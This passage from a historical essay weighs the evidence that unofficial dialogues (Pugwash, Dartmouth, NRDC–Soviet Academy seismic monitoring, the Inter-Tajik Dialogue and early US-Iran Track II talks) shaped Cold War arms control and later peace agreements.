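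Dean had told his Soviet counterpart, Vasily Kuznetsov, that he was "highly skeptical" of the Pugwash reports, but he was prepared to consider a larger concession. In his *Letter from Dean to Rusk and Foster, December 28*, he raised the possibility of giving up compulsory inspections altogether if scientists found that a good enough network of stations could identify every significant tremor. His superiors did not adopt the idea. In early 1963, FAS wrote that Moscow treated the boxes as a solution to the inspection problem, while Washington saw them as a supplement to inspections.

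The two sides moved closer on the number of inspections but never met.

| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted | Inspections a year Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3, by invitation |
| Early 1963 | 8, then 7 | 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with a hint of withdrawing the offer |

A misunderstanding made agreement harder. Khrushchev believed Dean had told Kuznetsov that two to four inspections might be enough, and thought he was meeting an American offer. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan prepared a joint message to Khrushchev, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. They called the difference over automatic stations "fairly narrow" but the difference between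 three inspections and seven "real and substantial". In the House of Commons, an MP proposed accepting fewer inspections in exchange for nine or ten stations, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Tests*. In April the two ambassadors took Khrushchev a compromise, reported in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, but it did not break the deadlock either.

### A treaty without boxes

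The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and required no stations or inspectors on any country's territory. The two sides had already settled how to monitor these tests before Khrushchev mentioned Pugwash to Kennedy. In the letter that praised the automatic stations, Khrushchev wrote that Washington no longer insisted on international control of them and that "there seems to be no difference between us on this point any longer". The automatic stations were meant to monitor a ban on underground tests, but the negotiators failed to agree on one. Underground testing continued, and a comprehensive treaty did not open for signature until 1996.

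Khrushchev had to drop a different demand before the partial ban could happen. In September 1962 he refused to sign one if the United States intended to keep testing underground. He wanted a pause in underground tests while talks continued, and suggested five years. Kennedy would not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that might lapse when the pause ended. By the summer of 1963 Khrushchev had accepted almost exactly the terms he had refused the year before.

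The test ban has several explanations, none of which involves the boxes. The Cuban missile crisis came in between, and the State Department notes that Khrushchev proposed further talks on nuclear tests in his message of 28 October 1962, as the crisis was ending. Von Hippel stresses the public outcry about fallout and calls the result "an environmental, not an arms-control Treaty". Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, credits Cousins, the editor who had arranged the first Dartmouth Conference. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, so he was acting as a backchannel rather than taking part in Track II diplomacy, despite the article's title.

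The treaty left out the black boxes, which weakens the case for giving that proposal credit for it. Pugwash's defenders can still argue that discussing the boxes kept the negotiations alive through a difficult winter, and that may be so. Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* mentions the pressure that Linus Pauling put on the two governments, but he did much of that as a public campaigner.

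Pugwash's proposal for the boxes certainly reached the governments, and they acted on it to the extent that it changed what they discussed for several months. But the test ban treaty they signed would probably have been almost the same without it.

### Why a defensive missile could be dangerous

The ABM Treaty is a better case for Pugwash because both governments adopted the policy of limiting missile defence that American scientists had urged on their Soviet colleagues. In 1962 the Soviet government still held a very different view of missile defence. That September its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed at the United Nations that the two superpowers keep a limited number of missiles during the first stage of disarmament, and his list of weapons to keep included missiles for shooting down other missiles. Pugwash (1964) claimed in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its discussions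 had inspired the plan. The physicist Bernard Feld welcomed the speech in a letter to the *New York Times* and did not object to keeping the anti-missile missiles.

The American scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) thought the weapons would worsen the arms race and damage crisis stability, which exists when neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Most people would not have objected to ABMs, because a missile that can only destroy other missiles sounds unthreatening.

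A simplified example shows why. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and neither could bear to be hit by 200 warheads. A surprise attack would destroy 70 per cent of the victim's missiles. The victim would fire the other 300 in reply and all of them would arrive, so neither country would gain by attacking.

Suppose each country then adds 250 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. A country that strikes first faces 300 warheads in return, of which only 50 land, and its leaders might think they could survive that. The interceptors are much less useful to a country that waits, because they would stop only 250 of as many as 1,000 warheads. In a crisis, each government therefore has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too.

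Trying to fix this starts an arms race. To be sure of landing 200 warheads after a surprise attack, each country now needs 450 surviving missiles instead of 200. If an attack would still destroy 70 per cent of its missiles, it must own 1,500. Each country has therefore built 500 more missiles in response to the 250 interceptors, without becoming any safer.

Real interceptors often miss, so these figures overstate how well the defence would work. But the argument holds even if the defence is poor, as long as the other side's planners fear it might be good. Something like this happened after the Soviet Union began to deploy interceptors around Moscow in 1962–63, eventually building 64. Von Hippel says the United States responded by developing missiles with several warheads each and adding thousands of warheads to overwhelm the interceptors.

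### Millionshchikov changes his mind

Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet delegation to Pugwash. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, he argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences. By the end of the year he was much more sympathetic to the American argument against them. In between, he had met the Americans several times at Pugwash and elsewhere, and Doty's study group had held its first meeting with Soviet scientists.

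*Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) gives the fullest account of what happened. Two American scientists who had met Millionshchikov before and after he changed his mind attributed the change to their informal meetings. According to British Pugwash, Millionshchikov later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting in 1964. These accounts differ about the occasion but agree on the year and the direction of the change. Together with his statement at Udaipur, which shows his earlier view, they are good evidence that a participant learned something. The evidence for other members of the delegation is weaker, partly because Soviet scientists left few records of their private views.

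Millionshchikov might have reached the same conclusion without meeting Americans. American scientists published their criticisms of missile defence, and some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash came to oppose it through their own reading and thinking. Evangelista regards these people as unusually independent, though, and a more conventional Soviet reader had reasons to resist the American arguments. The published articles mostly discussed American interests, and a rival's advice against building defences could be self-serving. The argument about crisis stability was also unfamiliar, since the Soviet military still planned to strike first if it believed an American attack was coming.

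At the meetings, the Americans could explain why a limit on missile defence would benefit the Soviet Union, and could answer objections over several months. They had been getting to know the Soviet scientists since 1957, during a period when scientists from the two countries had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy. Those relationships probably made the argument more persuasive, but the Americans had already worked it out at home and came to Pugwash to persuade the Soviet scientists of it.

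Millionshchikov first opposed ABMs in public at the Pugwash conference in Sochi in October 1969, a month before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki. The Soviet government had already agreed to negotiate by then, so its change of policy may have made his speech possible. British Pugwash places the two events side by side, which makes the speech look like a prelude to the talks.

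### Reaching the Soviet leadership

Only a handful of people decided Soviet policy on the subject, including the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and the members of a commission on arms control. The Pugwash scientists had connections to this group, and some of their superiors in the Academy were close to the top leaders. Evangelista (2023) argues in the lecture *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* that respect for scientists gave Soviet scientists privileged access to their leaders, while American scientists had to compete with other groups.

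However, access to leaders gave the scientists only an opportunity to influence them, and there is very little direct evidence of what the scientists said. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, from Russian Peace and Democracy, contains notes of a conversation held while Evangelista was writing his book. He had worked in the Soviet archives, but they held less than one might hope.

His book offers indirect evidence instead. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official spoke against it, and their disagreement drew political leaders' attention. Soviet officials attended the study group's meeting in Moscow that December. One Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent, who could have reported directly to the leadership. The president of the Academy is also known to have argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important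 meeting, though that meeting was about offensive missiles.

This makes it likely that Soviet leaders heard what the scientists thought, but not that it persuaded them. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, still Secretary of Defense, put the case against ABMs to Prime Minister Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it angrily and said that defence was moral. So three years after Millionshchikov had changed his mind, the scientists' argument had either not reached Kosygin or not convinced him.

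The Soviet position changed over the next few years. When SALT began, the Soviet side was eager to limit ABMs, and it later proposed extensive restrictions. The government now explained its policy in terms of strategic stability, both in public and in private. Evangelista takes this as a sign that the scientists had made the leaders familiar with the idea. That may be right, but diplomats often adopt the other side's vocabulary when they want an agreement, and Soviet negotiators knew which argument the Americans liked.

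A Soviet document also credits Pugwash directly. In September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Academy's ruling body on the first 15 years of Pugwash. Evangelista found it in the Academy's archive. It says that governments later examined several of the proposals discussed at Pugwash and used them "in working out international agreements and treaties". Millionshchikov believed that Pugwash proposals had led to agreements including the ABM Treaty, the test ban, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Seabed Treaty and the SALT agreement on offensive missiles.

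The report is valuable because its author wrote it at the time, for readers who knew the Soviet system from the inside. But he also headed the delegation and was writing to the institution that sent it abroad. His list includes nearly every major arms control agreement of the previous decade, including the test ban, even though the best-known Pugwash proposal for it had been dropped before the signing. The report would be better evidence if he had described a particular conversation with Brezhnev or Kosygin.

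### Why else Moscow might have agreed

Soviet leaders may have accepted limits on missile defence because they had stopped believing it would work. By 1972, failed projects and unfavourable internal assessments had left them fairly pessimistic. A government that thinks its interceptors will not work loses little by promising not to build more, and it does not need a theory of crisis stability to see that. Evangelista, however, thinks there was still enough optimism in Moscow that accepting limits was a real sacrifice, which needs explaining. The surviving evidence does not settle what Brezhnev and Kosygin believed when they chose their negotiating position, which matters greatly for judging Pugwash's influence.

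The Soviet leaders also wanted an agreement of some kind. Brezhnev and Kosygin hoped that success in arms control would improve relations with Washington. Evangelista adds in his lecture that the two arsenals were approaching parity, that the arms race was expensive, and that memories of the Second World War made the fear of another war genuine. These motives alone don't explain why the Soviets would want to limit ABMs in particular. Combined with doubts about the technology, they explain a good deal, because ABMs would then have been the smallest sacrifice.

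The American missile defence programme gave Soviet leaders another motive. They could have doubted their own interceptors and still feared what American engineers might build. Von Hippel recounts that in 1967 Richard Nixon made an alleged "gap" in missile defence a campaign issue, and President Johnson gave way and approved a national system. When the Army planned to put its nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, residents protested, and Congress began to listen to scientists who said the system would be easy to defeat. Nixon eventually traded the system for limits on the Soviet one.

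Soviet leaders would have heard the strategic argument against missile defence even if Pugwash had never met, because McNamara made it at Glassboro and the American delegation continued to make it during SALT. But they had more reason to suspect an American Secretary of Defense than the head of their own Academy's delegation, and Kosygin's reaction at Glassboro suggests that it may have mattered who made the argument.

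Without a backchannel, there would probably have been no agreement in 1972. By early 1971 the negotiators were stuck because Moscow wanted a treaty on ABMs alone, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, secretly worked out a compromise with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and the governments announced in May that they would pursue both. Moscow already wanted to limit ABMs before this compromise, so the backchannel is not an alternative to Pugwash as an explanation for the Soviet position.

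Von Hippel writes much more confidently that American scientists convinced Soviet scientists, who "convinced their leadership". The first claim is well supported, at least for Millionshchikov. For the second, he cites *Unarmed Forces*, as many other accounts do, so the agreement among these accounts adds little independent evidence. A review of the book in *Physics Today* found its argument powerful but acknowledged that such claims invite accusations of revisionism. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, write more cautiously of the organisation's "modest impact on world politics".

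Pugwash seems to have helped change the minds of some influential Soviet scientists, who probably helped their leaders understand why limits on ABMs made sense. The scientists' advice may have been decisive if the leaders still had hopes for missile defence, but if they had already given up on it, they would probably have agreed to limits anyway. Either way, the leaders had other reasons to want limits. There is much less reason to credit Pugwash with the broader change in Soviet strategy during the 1960s, from planning to strike first towards making sure it could strike back, because much of the pressure for that change came from the military.

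### What the ABM Treaty did

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It prohibited either country from defending its whole territory and allowed each side two ABM sites, one around the capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept the system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and declared its defences there fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to close them.

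Neither side therefore gave up much by signing the treaty. The United States had no plan for a system that could stop a full Soviet attack, and the Soviet Union had little hope of building a comparable system soon. A large deployment of ABMs was unlikely in the next few years with or without a treaty.

The limits on missile defence did not stop the arms race, as the scientists' argument might have suggested they would. The accompanying agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile. The Soviet stockpile grew rapidly through the 1970s. The United States had developed multiple warheads to defeat Soviet interceptors, but they proved useful for other purposes, and nobody proposed giving them up on the grounds that interceptors were now limited.

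The treaty's political effects were probably larger. Together with the agreement on offensive weapons, it showed that the two governments could negotiate about their most important weapons, and it made later negotiations easier. Both had now accepted, at least in public, that missile defences could be destabilising and that deterrence depended on both sides remaining vulnerable. In the 1980s the treaty also gave opponents of Ronald Reagan's planned space-based missile defences a legal argument against testing them.

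The treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave it in order to build defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

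## What did Dartmouth and the scientists' contacts of the 1980s change?

The Dartmouth Conference was for Americans and Soviets only, unlike Pugwash, where scientists from many countries argued about interceptors. Dartmouth's participants were mostly public figures at first, but later more of them were specialists who advised their governments on foreign policy. Its task forces, small groups that met between the full conferences, kept many of the same members for years.

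James Voorhees recounts the history of the Dartmouth Conference in *Dialogue Sustained*. According to the U.S. Institute of Peace, the book's co-publisher, the participants' ideas reached the public and policymakers in the two countries. The Institute also says the conference's impact "can never be measured precisely, but it was substantial", though that is hard to know without a way to measure it.

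### From Andover to the task forces

The third Dartmouth Conference was meeting in Andover, Massachusetts, on 22 October 1962, when President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. The participants decided to continue. They had no visible part in ending the crisis, but they made one useful contact at Andover. Félix Morlion, a Belgian priest with Vatican connections, came to ask whether the two sides would welcome an appeal for peace from the Pope. John XXIII broadcast one on 25 October. Norman Cousins, who had organised the conference, then began the backchannel between Kennedy and Khrushchev that preceded the test ban, and also carried messages for the Pope. Dartmouth provided the introduction, much as Pugwash did for Kissinger's contacts with Hanoi five years later.

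The task force on regional conflicts, founded in 1981, dealt with places where the superpowers backed opposing sides. Its American co-chair was Harold Saunders, a former Assistant Secretary of State who had worked on the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel. For a time his Soviet counterpart was Yevgeny Primakov, who then ran a research institute in Moscow and later became foreign minister. It is hard to name a decision about Afghanistan or the Middle East that either government took because of the task force. Its best-documented effect was on a war between other parties, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

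### The Inter-Tajik Dialogue

Tajikistan became independent in September 1991, and civil war broke out the following May. In 1993 members of the task force decided to test whether the Dartmouth method could help Tajiks design their own peace process. They contacted more than a hundred people to see who was willing to talk and able to listen, according to Conciliation Resources' *Inter-Tajik Dialogue*. Most of those they chose came from the second or third level of authority, where people can explore ideas more freely than leaders can.

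The group first met in Moscow in March 1993, with one American and one Russian as moderators. In the first three meetings, up to August, the participants mostly discussed their feelings about how the war had started and how each side was fighting it. After that, they met for three days about three times a year. They chose the agenda themselves, spent most of the second day looking for solutions, and agreed a memorandum on the third. Officials briefed them beforehand and received reports afterwards.

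Mullojanov (2023), in *Tajikistan's Peace Process*, gives the fullest evidence of influence. The Tajik dialogue met seven times before official talks began in 1994, and people connected with it later made up at least 20 to 30 per cent of the official negotiating teams. Its participants also tested proposals for the official talks. Two, a National Reconciliation Commission and a share of government posts for the opposition, became part of the settlement. A third, to include every political faction in the talks, failed. Everyone Mullojanov's team interviewed, from both sides, said that the dialogue had influenced the negotiations.

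Mullojanov belonged to the dialogue, and some of his interviewees were among its leading members. The overlap between participants and negotiators is good evidence that ideas passed from the dialogue to the negotiations, since the negotiators could hardly have forgotten what they had discussed a year or two earlier. It is weaker evidence of what the dialogue changed, because the organisers had looked for people with access to leaders, and leaders might have picked some of the same people as negotiators anyway.

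Mullojanov's own account also shows that outside threats pushed both sides toward the agreement. Russia threatened to stop supporting the Tajik government unless it negotiated. After the Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996, the Afghan commander Ahmad Shah Massoud asked Russia for military help. Russia's condition was that he expel the Tajik opposition's fighters from Afghanistan. Massoud told the opposition to settle with the government or lose its supplies. One interviewee recalled that the opposition balked shortly before the signing ceremony in June 1997, then signed within hours after Primakov, by then foreign minister, threatened to bomb its camps.

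The war would probably have ended at about the same time without the dialogue, because Russia, Iran and Massoud were all pressing for a settlement. But outside powers cared more about getting an agreement than about its terms, so people who had already worked out some of those terms could shape the agreement. The dialogue may also have helped the official talks begin, by showing in 1993 that the two sides could sit in a room together.

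The peace lasted, but power-sharing ended as President Emomali Rahmon's government gradually removed opposition members from their posts. In 2015 it banned the main Islamic party. The UK government's *Tajikistan case study* calls the result an "illiberal peace" and describes outside influence through both the UN talks and the dialogue as informal and indirect. According to the Sustained Dialogue Institute's *Tajikistan, 1993-2005*, the organisers continued the dialogue until 2005 and moved on to reconciliation and local development projects.

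The Dartmouth series held its twentieth full conference in 2015, and Stewart writes in *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue* that it has lasted more than 60 years. The Sustained Dialogue Institute described the conversations at one later session as "taut, even grim", with the Russians complaining about American newspapers and the Americans about trust. The organisers took this as a reason to keep meeting, and they may have been right, but during the life of the series it did not prevent Washington and Moscow from abandoning most of their arms control treaties.

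### A Soviet question for American physicists

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles useless. Critics called it "Star Wars" because many of the proposed weapons would be in space. Some Soviet scientists were puzzled that an American president was calling on scientists to build missile defences, because American physicists had spent the 1960s persuading them that such defences were dangerous. The Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking whether their American colleagues had changed their minds.

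Frank von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, and its director, Jeremy Stone, answered that they wanted the ABM Treaty "strengthened rather than weakened", as von Hippel recounts in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. They flew to Moscow that November, and the two groups began visiting each other.

Evgeny Velikhov headed the Soviet group. He was a physicist who ran the Soviet fusion programme and a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. He had taken part in Pugwash and in Paul Doty's study group, and he advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, say that in about 1980 he helped review a Soviet plan to put interceptors in orbit, which the reviewers rejected as too expensive and too easy to attack.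 In 1984 he went to London with Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader the next March.

Velikhov could tell Gorbachev directly what he thought, whereas historians have had to guess how Millionshchikov's opinions reached Brezhnev. Velikhov already knew, without American help, that space weapons had weaknesses. But according to von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, he and his colleagues realised that any Soviet proposal would also have to work in Washington, so they looked for American organisations that shared their aims.

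### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, Velikhov told von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already promoting a plan for seismic stations around both countries' test sites.

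The two men's organisations signed an agreement in Moscow on 28 May 1986, just after Velikhov returned from Chernobyl, where he had been advising on the reactor accident. Each side would set up three stations around the other's main test site. The project was meant to show that verification "is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or a ban, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). It would also collect data for estimating the size of explosions, which an existing agreement limited to 150 kilotons.

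The NRDC, a non-profit that depended on private donors, sponsored the American side, and its partner, the Soviet Academy, was a state body. Seismologists from the universities of California, Nevada and Colorado did the fieldwork, and Americans were to stay at the stations in the Soviet Union in rotating pairs for a year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*, the Soviets' stations in Nevada were to be on land that the U.S. government did not own. The article also quoted an American seismologist's "strong suspicion" that Moscow's motives were not purely scientific.

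Stations close to a test site are useful because high-frequency vibrations fade with distance. A seismometer 200 kilometres away can detect small explosions that a more distant one would miss, and the extra detail helps to distinguish them from earthquakes. Nearby measurements also show how the local rock carries the waves, which matters because the same bomb makes a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others. The stations had no Soviet tests to record that summer. In September 1987 the Americans and their Soviet partners set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity.

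The project could not show that a complete ban was verifiable, because a government that wanted to cheat could test somewhere else or muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The project mattered more politically. Khrushchev had haggled over a handful of inspections a year, and now the Soviet Union was letting Americans with their own instruments live near its most important test site.

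### How Moscow and Congress used the project

Some Politburo members strongly opposed the plan because it meant opening the Soviet site first and getting nothing equivalent in return. But the CPSU Central Committee endorsed "the agreement reached between the Soviet and American scientists" in its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. It acted on a memorandum whose signatories included the foreign minister, the defence minister and a senior KGB officer. The Americans set up their first station on the day of the resolution, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

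No other Cold War dialogue has left such direct evidence of official action. The Soviet leadership named the unofficial agreement and ordered ministries to carry it out. It probably would not have let American scientists into Kazakhstan that summer without a private partner, because Washington had not proposed joining the project, as Velikhov told reporters (*Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*).

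The same resolution also supports the seismologist's suspicion. In it, the leadership told the party's propaganda department to promote the project, publish an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda*, and air television footage of American scientists at a station.

Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram in the House of Representatives on 8 August 1986. The House then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union kept its own moratorium. Von Hippel and colleagues say the demonstration revived support for a test ban in Congress. The seismogram gave supporters useful evidence, but the House had already urged Reagan to resume talks on a ban in February, three months before the NRDC had an agreement. In October, House leaders dropped the moratorium provision just before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik.

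Verification was also only one of the administration's objections. A State Department official had told a private group in December 1984 that testing was important for "a credible U.S. deterrent", and officials also wanted to test devices for SDI. Better seismometers were irrelevant to both concerns. American tests continued until 1992, when Congress passed a law to end them. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia was observing its own moratorium. The seismic project had weakened the technical objection, but it was probably at most a small part of the reason testing ended.

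Velikhov and the NRDC later arranged other visits, often with members of Congress and reporters. In 1987 they took Americans to an unfinished radar in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty because it was far from the border and faced inland. The Soviet government later began to tear it down. In 1989 American scientists measured the radiation from a real warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea to see how inspectors might detect one. Another group visited a laser that the Pentagon had described as an anti-satellite weapon and found that it was not one.

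### Did private contacts produce the moratorium?

The seismic agreement came nine months after the moratorium began, so it cannot have caused the moratorium. Another private American group has a stronger claim to have influenced the decision. In January 1985 the Center for Defense Information, which retired officers helped to run, wrote to Gorbachev's predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, proposing a halt to tests. In April the Soviet ambassador brought a reply to the group's office, and the Soviet news agency Tass announced that Moscow had agreed to a moratorium at the group's urging. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* noted that Tass implied the Soviet Union would stop testing regardless, while the reply made this depend on other countries.

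The letter may have suggested the date or the form of the offer. But Moscow had a motive to exaggerate the letter's importance, since a concession to American citizens made their president look unreasonable. Gorbachev was courting opponents of nuclear weapons in the West, and earlier that month he had announced a freeze on deploying medium-range missiles.

The NRDC project might still have helped to prolong the moratorium. Gorbachev extended it on 18 August 1986, ten days after the House vote, and called the decision "as much political as military". FBIS (1986), the American government's service for monitoring foreign broadcasts, concluded that he was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in the United States and Western Europe. The stations made his offer more believable to those critics, which gave him a reason to keep it open for a few more months. But the United States went on testing, and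 the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

### Untying the package

That same month, on 28 February 1987, Gorbachev made a larger concession by separating medium-range missiles from the package he had offered at Reykjavik. There he had proposed deep cuts in nuclear weapons on condition that the United States not test its space weapons in space for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit failed. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and their countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles. The Soviet Union took longer to drop the condition for long-range missiles, which the two countries agreed to reduce in the START treaty of 1991.

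| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–12 October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit fails over SDI |
| 14 October 1986 | The Politburo asks for ways to defeat an American missile defence |
| 23 December 1986 | Andrei Sakharov returns to Moscow from exile |
| Early February 1987 | Kissinger and other prominent Americans visit Moscow |
| Mid-February 1987 | Sakharov attacks the package at Velikhov's forum |
| 28 February 1987 | Gorbachev separates medium-range missiles from the package |

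The case for the scientists' influence centres on a forum that Velikhov organised in Moscow that February, with hundreds of foreign guests. Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, argued there against the package. He said SDI would be "a Maginot Line in space", expensive and easy to get around, so there was no need to hold up arms cuts because of it. Two weeks later the leadership did much of what he had asked. Von Hippel and colleagues acknowledge that Velikhov and the physicist Roald Sagdeev had already been telling Gorbachev the same thing, but they think Sakharov's public argument helped to persuade the Politburo. All four writers, including Sagdeev and Cochran, took part in the events they describe.

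The public argument had limited reach in the Soviet Union. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, Sakharov complained that *Pravda* reported his criticism of SDI but left out his main points. But the night before he spoke, the KGB recorded a private conversation between him, Stone and von Hippel in his apartment. According to the Program on Science and Global Security's *Talk about Sakharov at Russia's Los Alamos* (2000), the head of the KGB sent a transcript to Gorbachev, who underlined parts of it. In the conversation, Stone said that SDI would collapse of its own weight. The underlining shows that Gorbachev read the transcript with some attention, but not that it changed his mind.

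Gorbachev was hearing similar advice from others. Kissinger, the former Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and other Americans out of office had come to Moscow a little earlier. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarises a conversation in which American visitors told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, that the package made progress impossible. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum about the visit. The visit was also unofficial, so if it mattered, it supports the case for Track II but not for the physicists' influence.

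Soviet weapons engineers may have mattered more than any of these visitors. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of a Central Committee adviser to reconstruct what happened inside the government. A commission under Velikhov concluded early on that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry continued anyway, and in July 1985 the leadership approved two huge research programmes that would have imitated SDI. Velikhov advised Gorbachev that year to find a cheaper, "asymmetrical" answer, according to a David Hoffman article summarised in Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009), but the approval of the two programmes shows that his advice took some time to prevail.

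It prevailed after Reykjavik, when the military and industry drew up detailed plans for defeating an American system. Missiles could burn their engines for a shorter time, giving space weapons less time to hit them, and could spin so that a laser would not heat one spot for long. They could also release more decoys, and other weapons could attack the American satellites directly. Most of this used proven technology and cost relatively little. Podvig argues that the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead with arms cuts. The plans did not reach the Defence Council until July 1987, but the work was well under way when Gorbachev untied the package.

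Velikhov and his colleagues wrote their public reports on SDI in close cooperation with American scientists. These reports probably reached much the same conclusions as the secret studies. The Americans may have improved the analysis or made it more credible, but Soviet readers could also learn what American physicists thought of SDI without meeting them. Evangelista notes that by 1987 more than half the physicists in the top 20 American departments had pledged not to work on it.

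### Gorbachev's own account

Gorbachev later gave scientists a good deal of credit. In a 2000 interview that Scarry (2015) reproduces on a blog, he recalled that Russian and American models of "nuclear winter" had been "a great stimulus to us". Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth after a nuclear war. He had also mentioned this research in a 1994 interview. He told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views, and named Velikhov and Georgy Arbatov, the head of a Soviet institute on the United States.

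This testimony is better than usual because it comes from the person who made the decisions rather than from someone who hoped to influence him. But he gave it years after leaving office, and it suited how he wanted to be remembered. It is also rather general. The nuclear winter research could explain why he wanted fewer nuclear weapons, but not why he stopped insisting in February 1987 on the limits to SDI he had demanded the previous October.

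Economic explanations have a similar gap. Military spending was a heavy burden that Gorbachev wanted to reduce, but Podvig found no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it made the burden substantially worse. In the documents he used, moving money to civilian purposes did not become a prominent subject until about 1988. Politics explains the timing better, because Reykjavik had shown that Reagan would not give up SDI, and Gorbachev needed an agreement. Von Hippel's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (2026) also gives much of the credit for the cuts to the mass movements against nuclear weapons in Western Europe and the United States, which pressured Reagan and which Gorbachev regarded as allies.

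The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, thinks Gorbachev felt a moral repugnance for nuclear weapons and had little wish to learn the technical details. If so, nobody had to convert him to disarmament, but he did need people he trusted to tell him he could safely stop arguing about SDI. Most of those who did so were Soviet. The Americans could add their knowledge of which offers Congress would notice and how long an expensive weapons programme was likely to outlast the president who started it.

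## Did privately funded talks with Iranians help produce the 2015 nuclear deal?

The United States and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since April 1980, when Iranian revolutionaries were holding the staff of the American embassy hostage. Since 2002 they have also disagreed about Iran's uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power stations need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. On 14 July 2015, after nearly 20 months of almost continuous negotiation, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, as Gibson recounts in *The Long Road to Tehran*. In return, the six powers lifted sanctions.

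Private meetings could have more influence between the United States and Iran than between the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Iranian officials hardly met, whereas Washington and Moscow had embassies in each other's capitals throughout the Cold War.

### The Stockholm meetings

The longest of the private dialogues grew out of a December 2001 conversation between Stephen Heintz, president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a New York foundation, and his old friend William Luers. Luers was a retired ambassador who sat on the Fund's board and ran the United Nations Association of the USA. He and his deputy, Suzanne DiMaggio, were on good terms with Mohammad Javad Zarif, who became Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in 2002 and supported the idea of unofficial talks.

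Arranging the first meeting took a year, partly because President George W. Bush had put Iran in an "axis of evil" that January. Slim (2010) reports in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)*, a review written for the Fund, that the Iranians liked having the United Nations Association as organiser because it made the talks look less bilateral. They also wanted a neutral host, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute took that role. They asked that the American team not include Iranian-Americans.

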